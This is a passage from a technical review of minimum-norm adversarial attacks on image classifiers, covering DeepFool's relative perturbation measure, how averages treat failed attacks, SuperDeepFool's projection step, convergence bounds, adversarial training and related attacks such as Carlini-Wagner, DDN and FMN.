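| Dataset and norm | Budget | Share of a mid-grey image's norm |
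|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 6.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 3.1% |

The common ℓ2 budget is 3 for ImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet budget is a slightly smaller share of the image's norm. All four percentages double on an image half as bright. A rule that allowed changes of up to 2% of the image's norm would be awkward as a threat model because the budget would depend on brightness. It would be 0.55 for the mid-grey CIFAR-10 image and 0.28 for the darker one.

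Even after conversion, an old ratio is hard to compare with newer results. The Network in Network model's ratio of 2.3% would be a distance of 0.64 on a mid-grey image, above the standard budget of 0.5. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran DeepFool on a much later undefended CIFAR-10 network and found a median distance of 0.26. The older network might have been harder to fool, or the difference could come from the preprocessing or from comparing a mean with a median.

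### Failed attacks and images the model already gets wrong

Any average of perturbation sizes, whether relative or absolute, depends on which images it includes. Suppose an attack runs on five images and succeeds on three, with perturbations of size 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It fails on the fourth and returns a perturbation of size 2.0. The model already misclassified the fifth, so the attack leaves it unchanged.

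| How the average treats the last two images | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out both | mean 0.30 |
| Leave out the failure, count the misclassified image as 0 | mean 0.23 |
| Count the failure as 2.0 and the misclassified image as 0 | mean 0.58 |
| Count the failure as infinite and the misclassified image as 0 | mean infinite, median 0.30 |

All of these conventions are defensible except the third, which counts failed perturbations as evidence of how large a perturbation has to be. This can still happen by accident. For example, HEART (2024), an extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, has a function that averages the recorded perturbation sizes over all inputs without checking which attacks succeeded. It also returns the model's ordinary and robust accuracy, so a user can see how many inputs the model still classified correctly under attack.

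*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* uses the first convention and averages only over images that the model originally classified correctly and the attack then fooled. It gives no average for projected gradient descent, because that attack doesn't minimise perturbation size. These averages can favour an attack that fails on the hardest images, since those images are left out of its average. Comparing attacks only on images where all of them succeeded is fair, but it excludes the images that would best distinguish a strong attack from a weak one.

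How a report counts images that the model already misclassifies affects comparisons between models. The DeepFool ratios count each one at the distance needed to change its wrong label. By this measure, CaffeNet (0.27%) looks 42% more robust than GoogLeNet (0.19%). But CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of the unaltered images and GoogLeNet 31.3%. If those images were on average as far from the boundary as the others, counting them as zero would reduce the ratios to about 0.15% and 0.13%, and CaffeNet's advantage to about 19%.

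Leaving out misclassified images can also favour an inaccurate model, because only the images easiest for it remain. In a similar case, Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear MNIST classifier with an extremely strong penalty on large weights. Fooling it took an average distortion of 0.14, more than twice the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers, but its test error was 20%, compared with 1.64% for the network. An average perturbation size is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

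### Mean or median

Later researchers have mostly reported the median of the absolute sizes. The median is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images, as *AttackBench* points out, so it can be compared directly with the budgets of bounded attacks. It also stays finite when an attack fails on some images.

A few very robust images can raise the mean distance but barely change the median. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report both for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under five attacks, and the mean is larger in all ten cases. Under their own attack, SuperDeepFool, the network they trained was more robust than an earlier one by both measures. Its mean distance was 31% larger (1.06 versus 0.81), and its median was 38% larger (1.01 versus 0.73).

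The median isn't finite when an attack succeeds on fewer than half the images. On one MNIST network with strong defences, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 4.63% of images, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues print a dash instead of a median. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), which plots the median against the number of queries, leaves out the curve of any attack that succeeds on fewer than half the images.

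At the other extreme, the median is zero for a model that misclassifies at least half the images without any attack. *σ-zero* (2024), a paper on an attack that changes as few values as possible, reports a median of 0 for two networks. The success rates within a budget of 10 were 85.1% and 86.2%, which include images the attack had to change, but the median doesn't reflect the size of those changes.

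A median taken only over successes also differs from one that counts failures as infinite. Against the same defended MNIST network, the FMN attack succeeded on 89% of images with a median of 1.34, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them with a median of 1.37. If FMN's median leaves out its failures, FMN succeeded within that distance on only about 45% of all images, and the comparison favors FMN. The gap of 0.03 is too small to rank the two attacks unless both medians treat failures the same way.

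Finally, the median is only one point in the distribution of distances, so two networks can have the same median even if one of them has many images right next to the decision boundary. AttackBench adds that a median doesn't show whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger budgets or gets stuck, perhaps because of a programming error. The mean uses every distance and can be interpreted as an area under the robustness curve, but it needs a finite distance for every image.

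Even so, one median can be more informative than a success rate at a badly chosen budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Both versions had a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but SuperDeepFool found median ℓ2 distances of 0.21 with max-pooling and 0.16 without it. The difference also showed at a smaller budget of 2/255, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.2% with max-pooling and 1.1% without it.

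### Other relative measures

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as ‖r‖₂/√n, the root-mean-square change per pixel value. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, √n is the ℓ2 norm of a completely white image, so their measure is also a ratio, but its denominator is the same for every image of a given size and is never zero. Brightness, mean subtraction and colour inversion don't affect the measure. It still depends on the pixel scale, but dividing by the range of pixel values would remove that dependence. For a mid-grey image, it is half of DeepFool's ratio.

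Dividing by √n strongly affects comparisons between datasets. Szegedy and colleagues give an average distortion of 0.0065 for 64 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich", a tenth of the 0.065 for one of their MNIST networks. If we assume about 150,000 values per photograph, the ℓ2 lengths are about 2.5 for AlexNet and 1.8 for the MNIST network, so the ImageNet perturbations are longer in total despite being smaller per pixel. The distortion per pixel is closer to what a viewer might notice, while the total length is the quantity that the minimum-norm problem minimizes.

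Researchers who attack speech recognition use decibels. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that the system DeepSpeech transcribed them as phrases of the attacker's choice. They measured the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

This is the logarithm of the ℓ∞ ratio that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. Carlini and Wagner targeted ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time, with a mean of −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's peak amplitude is about 2.8% of the recording's. Most results lay between −15 dB (18%) and −45 dB (0.6%). Attacks that started from classical music instead of speech needed louder perturbations, with a mean of −20 dB (10%).

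Averaging decibels means averaging logarithms, which gives less weight to large ratios than ρ_adv does. For example, ratios of 18% and 0.6% are about −15 and −45 dB. Their average in decibels is −30 dB, or 3.2%, but their ordinary average is about 9%. The mean of −31 dB therefore doesn't imply that the average ratio was 2.8%.

A relative measure suits sound better than pictures. Silence is a natural zero for sound, whereas the choice of black or white as zero for a picture is arbitrary, and a faint noise is harder to hear under a loud recording than under a quiet one. The measure still depends only on the loudest moment in each signal, so one loud bang in an otherwise quiet recording makes every perturbation look small. *WaveGuard* (2021), which presents a defence for speech recognition, reports both the relative loudness and the absolute ℓ∞ size of perturbations. Its attacks start from an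 ℓ∞ limit of 500, on a scale where the loudest possible value is about 32,768, and reduce the limit by a fifth after every success. A change of 500 is 2% of the peak value in a recording that peaks at 25,000 and 10% in one that peaks at 5,000.

In tabular data, each input is a row of features such as income or age, and a norm of zero rarely means anything. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) instead compares a perturbation's size with the distance from the original row to its closest neighbour in the dataset. If the perturbation is much smaller than that distance, the altered row is still closer to the original than to any other row. Both lengths use a norm that weights some features more than others, to reflect which changes an expert would likely notice.

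The same comparison would work for images, and it would pass the tests that ρ_adv fails, because inverting the colours or subtracting a mean leaves the distances between images unchanged. But it depends on the dataset. Adding images can bring the neighbours closer, and a duplicate reduces the distance to zero.

### Where the ratio is still in use

DeepFool's ratio appears in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as "empirical robustness", a function in the *art.metrics* module that refers users to the DeepFool paper. The function runs an attack, keeps the inputs whose predicted class changed and averages ‖r‖/‖x‖ over them. It uses the attack's own norm if there is one and ℓ2 otherwise. The user chooses the attack, so the result is close to ρ_adv only if that attack is designed to find small perturbations. With a bounded attack, the function would largely measure the perturbation budget.

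Holistic AI, another library for testing models, offers the same measure to compare models and defences by the relative size of the perturbations that fool them. Its *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* includes an example with two inputs. The attack makes both inputs 10% larger but changes the prediction only for the first, and the function returns 0.1, the ratio for that input alone.

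When no attack succeeds, the function returns 0.0, the same score as a model that the tiniest change would fool. A model that resisted every attack therefore appears to be the weakest possible. Anyone who sorts models by this score needs to look at the success rate first. Returning an infinite or missing value would have been safer.

In research from 2025 and 2026, the ratio appears in theoretical work, such as Daniely and Mehalel's bound of order ‖x‖/√n, but experiments with DeepFool tend to report absolute sizes. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) uses a modified DeepFool to hide false signals from a detector in a car's internal network. It reports the mean ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of the perturbations and a 99% success rate. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) tests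 a defence modelled on the eye. It measures worst-case robustness by the ℓ2 length of DeepFool's perturbation when the attack succeeds within 100 steps.

Papers use ρ for different quantities. In the retina study, ρ is the perturbation itself, and its length is not divided by anything. Scionis and colleagues write ρ(ε) for robust accuracy at budget ε. They scale all inputs to between 0 and 1 and plot absolute distances, so they don't need to divide by ‖x‖ to remove the units. Moosavi-Dezfooli himself has moved away from the ratio. In SuperDeepFool, he and his co-authors report median ℓ2 distances and the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

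## How close DeepFool comes to the true minimum

DeepFool can return a perturbation longer than the minimum for two reasons. It stops at the first point where the label changes, which may lie well past the decision boundary. It may also move in a direction that isn't perpendicular to the boundary, and so cross it somewhere other than the nearest point. Shortening the perturbation until it ends on the boundary removes the first error but not the second, so researchers can measure the two separately.

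### Both errors in one example

As an example, a classifier predicts class A where the score f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂² is positive, which is inside an ellipse 4 wide and 2 high, and class B outside it. At the input (1, 0.5), ignoring pixel limits, the score is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −4). DeepFool's first step is −2 × (−2, −4)/20 = (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.447. The score at the new point, (1.2, 0.9), is −0.68, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops.

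The step is too long because the score falls faster as the input moves outwards. The tangent plane at the starting point has a constant slope, so it reaches zero later than the score does. At a fraction t of the step, the score is 2 − 2t − 0.68t², which is zero at t = 0.789. Shrinking the step to that fraction gives a perturbation of length 0.353.

The smallest perturbation ends at about (1.111, 0.832), where the line from the input meets the ellipse at a right angle.

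| Perturbation | Value | Size | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.447 | 28% |
| DeepFool, shrunk to the boundary | (0.158, 0.315) | 0.353 | 0.9% |
| Smallest | (0.111, 0.332) | 0.350 | none |

Almost all of the error here comes from overshooting. The shrunk perturbation meets the boundary about 7° from the perpendicular, which adds very little to its length. On a flat boundary, an angle α from the perpendicular multiplies the length by 1/cos α, an increase of 0.8% at 7° and 41% at 45°.

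### Two tests on trained networks

The true minimum is unknown for a large network, but the smallest perturbation must end on the decision boundary and be perpendicular to it wherever the boundary is smooth. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool's perturbations for both properties.

The first test ran DeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 network, multiplied each perturbation by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and counted how many still changed the label. If every perturbation ended exactly on the boundary, the count would drop sharply as soon as γ fell below 1. The sharp drop came only near γ = 0.9, so a typical perturbation was about 10% too long. DeepFool deliberately lengthens its perturbations by 2% to push them past the boundary, but that alone would put the drop near γ = 0.98.

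The second test measures the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient of the score at its end point. The cosine is 1 when the two are parallel, as they should be for the smallest perturbation. On three CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's averages were:

- 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, which corresponds to an angle of 27°;
- 0.14 on ResNet-18, or 82°;
- 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, or 78°.

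The result for LeNet is reasonably good, but on the two larger networks the perturbations are closer to parallel to the boundary than perpendicular to it. They are still far from random, since a random direction in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

These cosines do not translate directly into distances. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would mean a perturbation almost five times as long as necessary, but the gaps Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found were smaller. They computed the gradients at the end of the full perturbation, which may be past the boundary, and a network's gradient can change direction considerably over a short distance.

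A further experiment allows a rough split between the two errors. They shrank the perturbations from DeepFool and from SuperDeepFool, their improved version, back to the boundary. The table uses SuperDeepFool's shrunk result as a stand-in for the true minimum on four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool, shrunk | SuperDeepFool, shrunk | Share of the gap due to overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
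| Ordinary WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 30% |
| Adversarially trained, first | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Adversarially trained, second | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Adversarially trained, third | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 72% |

Direction matters far more here than in the ellipse example. On the ordinary network it accounts for most of the gap, and its true share may be larger because SuperDeepFool's result is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, since the same paper elsewhere gives DeepFool's median on an ordinary WRN-28-10 as 0.26 rather than 0.19 and doesn't explain the difference.

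### What the convergence proof covers

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating DeepFool's step leads to a point on the decision boundary. Their result is for a two-class score F whose gradient changes smoothly. It uses three quantities:

- ε is the radius of a ball around the input that contains at least one boundary point.
- ζ is a lower limit on the length of the gradient inside the ball.
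- β limits how fast the gradient can change: between two points, it changes by at most β times the distance between them.

The printed condition, ε < (ζ/β)², can't be right because it compares a length, ε, with the square of another length, ζ/β. Whether it holds therefore depends on the scale of the pixel values, even though DeepFool takes the same steps whatever the scale. For example, if ε = 0.3 and ζ/β = 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, the condition fails because 0.3 is more than 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead, ε becomes 76.5 and (ζ/β)² becomes about 16,256, so the condition holds.

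The proof in the appendix contains a better condition. Let sₙ be the length of the nth step, which ends at xₙ. DeepFool chooses each step to make the linear approximation zero, so the score left at xₙ is just the error of that approximation:

|F(xₙ)| ≤ (β/2) sₙ²

Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the length of the next step:

sₙ₊₁ = |F(xₙ)| / ‖∇F(xₙ)‖ ≤ (β/2ζ) sₙ²

The steps therefore shrink towards zero if the first one is shorter than 2ζ/β, which is also a length. The input must also stay in the region where the limits ζ and β apply, and the published proof does not show that it does.

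The squared ratio comes from a slip that is easier to see in the fuller proof in the first version of *Revisiting DeepFool* (Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023). The proof limits the size of the score inside the ball to 2βε, but β limits changes in the gradient, not in the score. If K is the corresponding limit for the score, the condition becomes ε < ζ²/(βK), whose right-hand side is again a length.

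A general result on Newton's method supports the corrected version. *New versions of Newton method* (2017) shows that when there are more unknowns than equations, the ordinary method converges if the starting score is at most 2ζ²/β, in the notation used here. Dividing both sides by ζ gives the same limit on the first step, 2ζ/β. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness assumption, but *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) proves fast local convergence for a class of non-smooth functions, under further assumptions about the set of solutions.

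None of these results requires the perturbation to be perpendicular to the boundary, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. In the ellipse example, repeating the step past the first change of label gives steps of 0.447, 0.090 and 0.004. The input converges to a boundary point 0.354 from its starting point, which is still further than the minimum distance of 0.350. The actual algorithm also stops at the first change of label, so it may never get as close to the boundary as the proof guarantees.

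### An error bound near the boundary

A bound on the error itself requires a limit on how much the boundary curves. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove one for a simpler method than DeepFool. They compute the gradient once, at the original input, and search along that straight line for the first boundary point. With several classes, they can do this for each rival class and keep the closest result. If t(x) is the distance found, then for every input close enough to the boundary

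Δ(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ ρ Δ(x)

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. The left half holds for any successful attack. The right half is the new part, because it turns the result of a search into a lower bound: no perturbation smaller than t(x)/ρ can change the answer.

The proof combines two facts about a smooth boundary. Close to it, the gradient at x makes an angle of less than some α with the direction to the nearest boundary point. The boundary around that point also stays between two parallel planes, each at a distance of at most cos(2α) × Δ(x) from it. A line that starts at x and is tilted by at most α must pass the further plane within a distance of

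(1 + cos 2α) Δ(x) / cos α = 2 cos α × Δ(x)

so ρ = 2 cos α. When α is 45°, the two planes coincide and the boundary has to be flat, and a line tilted by 45° reaches a flat boundary after √2 times the shortest distance. When α is close to zero, the boundary may curve more, and the guarantee weakens to a factor of 2.

The guarantee holds only within a certain radius of the boundary, which depends on the shortest gradient and the strongest curvature nearby. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the value that Brau and colleagues recommend, this radius is about 0.13 times the ratio of that gradient's length to that curvature. In the ellipse example the ratio is at most 4/8, so the guarantee covers only inputs within about 0.07 of the boundary. This is very cautious, since the input (1, 0.5) is 0.350 away and the search along its gradient still gives 0.353, which is less than 1% too long.

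That ratio is hard to compute for a deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the radius from test images. They looked for the smallest distance at which t(x) exceeded ρ times the best known answer. The estimate was 0.59 on MNIST, where the average distance was 1.33, and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.49. They also checked whether four attacks, including DeepFool, could find adversarial examples closer than t(x)/ρ inside the estimated radius. The attacks found none on MNIST, but they broke the bound for one image on CIFAR-10. An estimated radius is therefore useful evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

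The bound does not apply to DeepFool, which recomputes the gradient and can change direction at every step. Brau and colleagues did, however, compare DeepFool with a much slower search that minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty for failing to change the answer. It tries a series of penalty weights and takes up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. The table shows how much larger the average perturbations from the two fast methods were:

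| Dataset | DeepFool | Search along the first gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29% | 24% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 32% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 122% |
| German traffic signs | 20% | 40% |

DeepFool benefits from recomputing the gradient when the input is far from the boundary, because the first gradient is unreliable there. When the input is close to the boundary, the single-line search is accurate and has the advantage of a bound. The slow search may itself miss the smallest perturbation, so DeepFool's excess over the true minimum may be larger than the table shows.

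### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction by using the gradient at the point DeepFool reaches instead of the gradient at the start. Suppose that DeepFool has moved the input from x₀ to a point x̃ with a different label. Let w be the gradient at x̃ of the new class's logit minus the original class's. SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

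x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²] w

This projection treats the boundary as a flat surface through x̃, perpendicular to w, and moves to the point on that surface nearest to x₀. The algorithm stops if the new point still has the changed label; otherwise, DeepFool runs again from that point, followed by another projection.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool reaches (1.2, 0.9), where the gradient is parallel to (1, 3). SuperDeepFool projects DeepFool's perturbation, (0.2, 0.4), onto that direction, which gives (0.14, 0.42), with a length of 0.443. The label is still B, so SuperDeepFool stops after one projection. The new perturbation is barely shorter, but it points in a much better direction. Shrinking it to the boundary gives a length of 0.3496, which matches the true minimum to four decimal places. This shrinking is essential here, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do it with a line search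 at the end of the attack.

A projection can't make a perturbation longer, because it multiplies the length by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and w. The paper proves that repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to nothing. On their own they could lead straight back to the original image, so they have to alternate with DeepFool steps, which move the input towards the boundary. SDF(m, n) denotes m DeepFool steps followed by n projections, and SDF(∞, 1) runs DeepFool until the label changes before projecting once. The variants gave these results on a small CIFAR-10 network:

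| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Median ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.15 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 22 | 0.13 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 26 | 0.14 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 30 | 0.11 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 32 | 0.10 |

SDF(∞, 1), the version usually called SuperDeepFool, reduced the median by a third but used a little over twice as many gradients. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues report that the mean fell by a similar amount, from 0.17 to 0.11. They also found that three projections in a row did worse than one, and speculate that the later ones undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

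The improvement was larger on bigger or better-defended networks:

| Network | DeepFool: median, gradients | SuperDeepFool: median, gradients |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26, 14 | 0.09, 25 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29, 19 | 0.10, 32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31, 23 | 0.09, 37 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.36, 34 | 0.80, 49 |
| Strongly defended network, MNIST | 5.31, 43 | 1.37, 52 |

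DeepFool's median was 1.7 to 3.9 times as large as SuperDeepFool's. Some of that gap comes from SuperDeepFool's final line search rather than its projection. SuperDeepFool's median of 0.09 on WRN-28-10 matches its result with a line search in the earlier comparison. In that comparison, a line search also lowered DeepFool's median from 0.19 to 0.16.

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are much closer to perpendicular than DeepFool's, with average cosines of 0.92 on LeNet, 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10. They are still not exact minima, since a cosine of 0.72 is an angle of 44°. The convergence proofs cover the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not the algorithm that alternates between them. A perturbation can pass both tests without being the smallest, like the one that reaches the far side of the circle in the earlier example.

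In the ℓ∞ version, the projection moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction of the sign of its entry in w. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this version reduced DeepFool's median ℓ∞ distance from 0.031 to 0.019 on one and from 0.043 to 0.027 on the other. A targeted version succeeded on only 98.2% of images, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues leave explaining the failures to future work.

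### Training on small perturbations in 2015

An attack's accuracy matters for training as well as measurement, because researchers also train networks on the images it produces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. They trained one copy of each network on DeepFool's examples and another on examples from the fast gradient sign method.

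Training on DeepFool's examples raised ρ_adv by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on the CIFAR-10 Network in Network model. A single pass was enough for a significant improvement. Training on the fast gradient sign examples could instead make a network less robust than before. It also increased the error rate on unaltered test images:

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool examples | After fast gradient sign examples |
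|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 or 3 before training on them, and found that larger perturbations produced less robust networks. An oversized perturbation can turn a "1" into something that looks like a "7", and training the network to call it a "1" teaches it a mistake. The test supports their explanation well because it changes the size of the perturbations but not their direction.

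Training on fast gradient sign examples isn't necessarily harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that MNIST test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84% after such training. They used a modified loss function, whereas the 2015 experiment trained only on perturbed images.

A coarse attack can also mislead us about whether training has worked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the Network in Network model on fast gradient sign examples, this time with a 90% lower learning rate, and used both attacks to measure its robustness after each training pass. The fast gradient sign method, the coarser attack, showed a much larger improvement than DeepFool did and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass.

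DeepFool can also exaggerate differences in robustness between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without max-pooling. DeepFool's median distance was 0.90 with max-pooling and 0.40 without it, so max-pooling seemed to more than double the network's robustness. SuperDeepFool's medians differed by only about 30%. This casts some doubt on the robustness gains of 40% to 50% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2015, because they also measured them with DeepFool. If training increased DeepFool's error, part of the gain would not be real.

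### Later training results

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated the idea with SuperDeepFool on a much larger network. They trained a WRN-28-10 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, then on SuperDeepFool's examples for 60 more, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 size of 2.6. They compared it with a network that Rony and colleagues had trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack. That network was a strong baseline because it had proved more robust than one trained with projected gradient descent.

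The new network classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly, against 89.0% for the older one. The new network's median distance was 37% to 49% larger under four of the five attacks and the same under the fifth, FMN. (The first version of the paper lists gains of 28% to 35% for those four attacks, but these are differences between the medians, such as 1.02 − 0.73 = 0.29, written as percentages.) SuperDeepFool found the smallest median distance for the new network, which was trained on SuperDeepFool's examples, so the network had not merely learned to resist that attack.

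The advantage under AutoAttack was less consistent:

| Budget | Robust accuracy, trained with DDN | Robust accuracy, trained with SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| ℓ∞, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| ℓ∞, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 images, giving a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 0.6-point difference at the usual ℓ2 budget could be due to chance. The better results at 8/255 and 10/255 are more convincing, particularly because the network was trained only on ℓ2 perturbations.

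The new network's scores also curved less around each image. The average ratio of curvature to gradient length was 74 for an ordinary network, 4.3 for the one trained with DDN and 1.7 for the one trained with SuperDeepFool. Lower curvature makes a linear approximation accurate over a longer distance, so DeepFool should have smaller relative errors on such networks. This fits the line-search comparison, where DeepFool's median was about twice SuperDeepFool's shrunk result on the ordinary network and 1.3 to 1.9 times as large on the adversarially trained ones.

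Training on minimal perturbations has not produced the most robust networks. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a 2021 network trained with improved data augmentation had a robust accuracy of 82.3% under AutoAttack, 14 points above the SuperDeepFool-trained one. A 2018 method called MMA training, which directly tries to increase each image's distance from the boundary, reached 67.6%, or 63.4% when SuperDeepFool replaced one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they were comparing attacks as sources of training examples, not trying to build the best defence. They left out the extra regularisation terms that stronger training methods use, and did not test whether SuperDeepFool's examples would improve those methods.

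## Other ways to search for the minimum

DeepFool stops as soon as the model's answer changes. Most other minimum-norm attacks keep searching after that, so they have to balance keeping the perturbation small against keeping the answer wrong. These aims conflict because shrinking the perturbation tends to bring back the correct answer, and making the answer more wrong tends to require a larger perturbation. The table groups the main attacks by how they handle this conflict.

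| Approach | Attacks | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise a weighted sum of both aims | L-BFGS attack | ℓ2 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Adjust a size limit during the search | DDN | ℓ2 |
| | FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| | APGD_min | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Stay close to the decision boundary | FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| | Brendel and colleagues | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Adjust the weight during the search | ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2 |
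| | PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Replace the count of changed values with a smooth function | σ-zero | ℓ0 |

Let L be the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. L is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. For example, the two-pixel classifier from earlier has L = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.4. At the image (0.5, 0.1), L is 1.5 and its gradient has length 5, so the boundary is 1.5/5 = 0.3 away if we ignore pixel limits.

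### Penalty methods

Szegedy and colleagues combined the two aims in a single sum. With the weight c on the wrong-answer term, an attack of this kind minimises

‖r‖² + c · loss(x + r)

where the loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. If c is too small, the best perturbation is too short to change the answer. If c is too large, the perturbation may be longer than necessary. The attack therefore has to run again for each value of c it tries.

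Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy as the loss, which keeps falling after the answer has changed, as the model becomes more confident in the new answer. In the two-pixel example, c = 0.24 puts the perturbation exactly on the boundary, at a length of 0.30. With c = 1, its length is 0.55, almost twice the minimum.

Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with max(L, 0), which stops falling at the boundary. In the example, c = 0.06 gives a perturbation of length 0.15, halfway to the boundary, but every c from 0.12 upwards gives exactly 0.30. The result is therefore less sensitive to c. The choice still matters in a real network, because with a large c the size of the perturbation has little effect on the search at first, and the search may end at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that succeeds and look for it by binary search.

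They also removed the pixel limits from the problem by writing the altered image as

x + r = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The right-hand side is always between 0 and 1, so the attack can follow the gradient with respect to w without clipping. Each step is w ← w − α∇(‖r‖² + c · max(L, 0)), where Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, sets the step sizes. Replacing the zero with −κ, where κ is a positive constant, makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by κ.

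### Moving the size limit

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, needs no weight c. It keeps a current radius ε and repeats two operations:

- It adds a gradient step that raises the loss to the perturbation, then rescales the result to length ε.
- It multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the answer is wrong and by 1 + γ if it is still right, typically with γ = 0.05.

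DDN's gradient step rotates the perturbation towards the direction that raises the loss fastest, until the perturbation and the gradient are parallel. The changes in radius keep the input close to the decision boundary. DDN therefore moves towards a point that meets both conditions for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation.

The starting radius matters because each step changes it by only 5%. Going from 1 to 0.1 takes 45 successful steps in a row.

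FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), by Pintor and colleagues, estimates the radius instead. Until it finds a wrong answer, it sets

ε = ‖r‖ + L/‖∇L‖q

where q denotes the dual norm. The second term is DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance, so in the two-pixel example the first radius is exactly 0.3. After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows the radius much as DDN does, but reduces γ over the run to damp the oscillation around the boundary. The perturbation itself follows

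r ← Π(r − α∇L/‖∇L‖₂)

where Π projects it back to size ε if it is too large, and clipping then enforces the pixel limits. DDN also stretches perturbations that are shorter than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that this constant rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially ℓ0 and ℓ1. Under ℓ0, FMN's projection simply keeps the ε largest changes and sets the others to zero.

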